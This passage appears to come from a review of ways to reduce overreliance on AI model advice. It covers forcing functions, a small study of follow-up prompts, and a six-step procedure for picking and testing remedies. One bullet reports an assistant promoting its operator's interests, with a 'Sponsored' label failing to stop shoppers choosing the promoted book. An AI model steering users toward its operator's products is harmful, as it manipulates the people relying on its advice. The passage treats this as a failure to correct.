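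| Forcing functions | nothing special | think instead of clicking through | can appear just before the decision |
| Several AIs | make different errors | compare the reasons | another model can review the whole transcript |

Forcing functions look most likely to keep working in a long conversation, because they can apply to the final decision no matter how many replies came before it. They would also be the most annoying if they appeared after every reply. Nobody has yet shown that software can reliably detect when a user needs one.

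Advising users to question a chatbot may make them more confident without making them more accurate, though the evidence comes from a very small sample. Kim and colleagues conducted the only study here with live conversations. Before their main experiment, they watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT, then had them repeat the tasks using follow-up prompts, such as asking why the answer might be wrong. People gave the same final answer in 44 of 47 cases. Their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in 8.

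The combination of rewards and immediate feedback that helped in Shaw and Nave's puzzles would be hard to build into an ordinary assistant.

### A procedure for choosing a remedy

1. **Identify the failure.** Measure RAIR and RSR without any remedy. If RAIR is low and RSR is high, people are ignoring good advice, and warnings would probably make this worse. The assistant should state its main recommendation more clearly instead.
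2. **Check that people could have noticed the errors.** Give the wrong replies to a few careful people with plenty of time and web access. If they cannot find the mistakes either, improve the model or have it refer such questions to a human expert.
3. **Match the remedy to the failure.**
   - If a reliable page would have exposed the error, put a link beside the claim. Measure how many people open it, how long they take, and RSR.
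   - If the model is usually unsure when it is wrong, hedge those answers or mark the doubtful facts. Measure how often the marked answers are in fact right, and how often people then reject them.
   - If people abandon right answers of their own, ask for their answer before showing the advice. Measure RSR, time and how many people give up.
   - If the model is confidently wrong, add a differently built model or a human reviewer. Measure how often both make the same mistake.
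   - If the assistant promotes its operator's interests, change its instructions, since a "Sponsored" label left most shoppers choosing the promoted book. Measure how many people still choose the promoted option.
4. **Run a randomised test in live conversation.** Give people with and without the remedy the same mix of right and wrong advice. Decide beforehand how large a loss of RAIR would be acceptable, and recruit enough people to detect it.
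5. **Weight the results by the real error rate.** Suppose a remedy makes people reject 10 more of every 100 wrong answers and 1 more of every 100 right ones. If the assistant is right 95% of the time, then in 10,000 decisions people reject 50 more wrong answers and 95 more right ones. The remedy is worthwhile only if accepting a wrong answer does about twice as much harm as rejecting a right one. That may well be true of a missed stroke, but probably not of a restaurant recommendation.
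6. **Measure again after several weeks of ordinary use.** By then some users will have learned to click past the question or ignore the red figures, and RSR may have returned to where it started.
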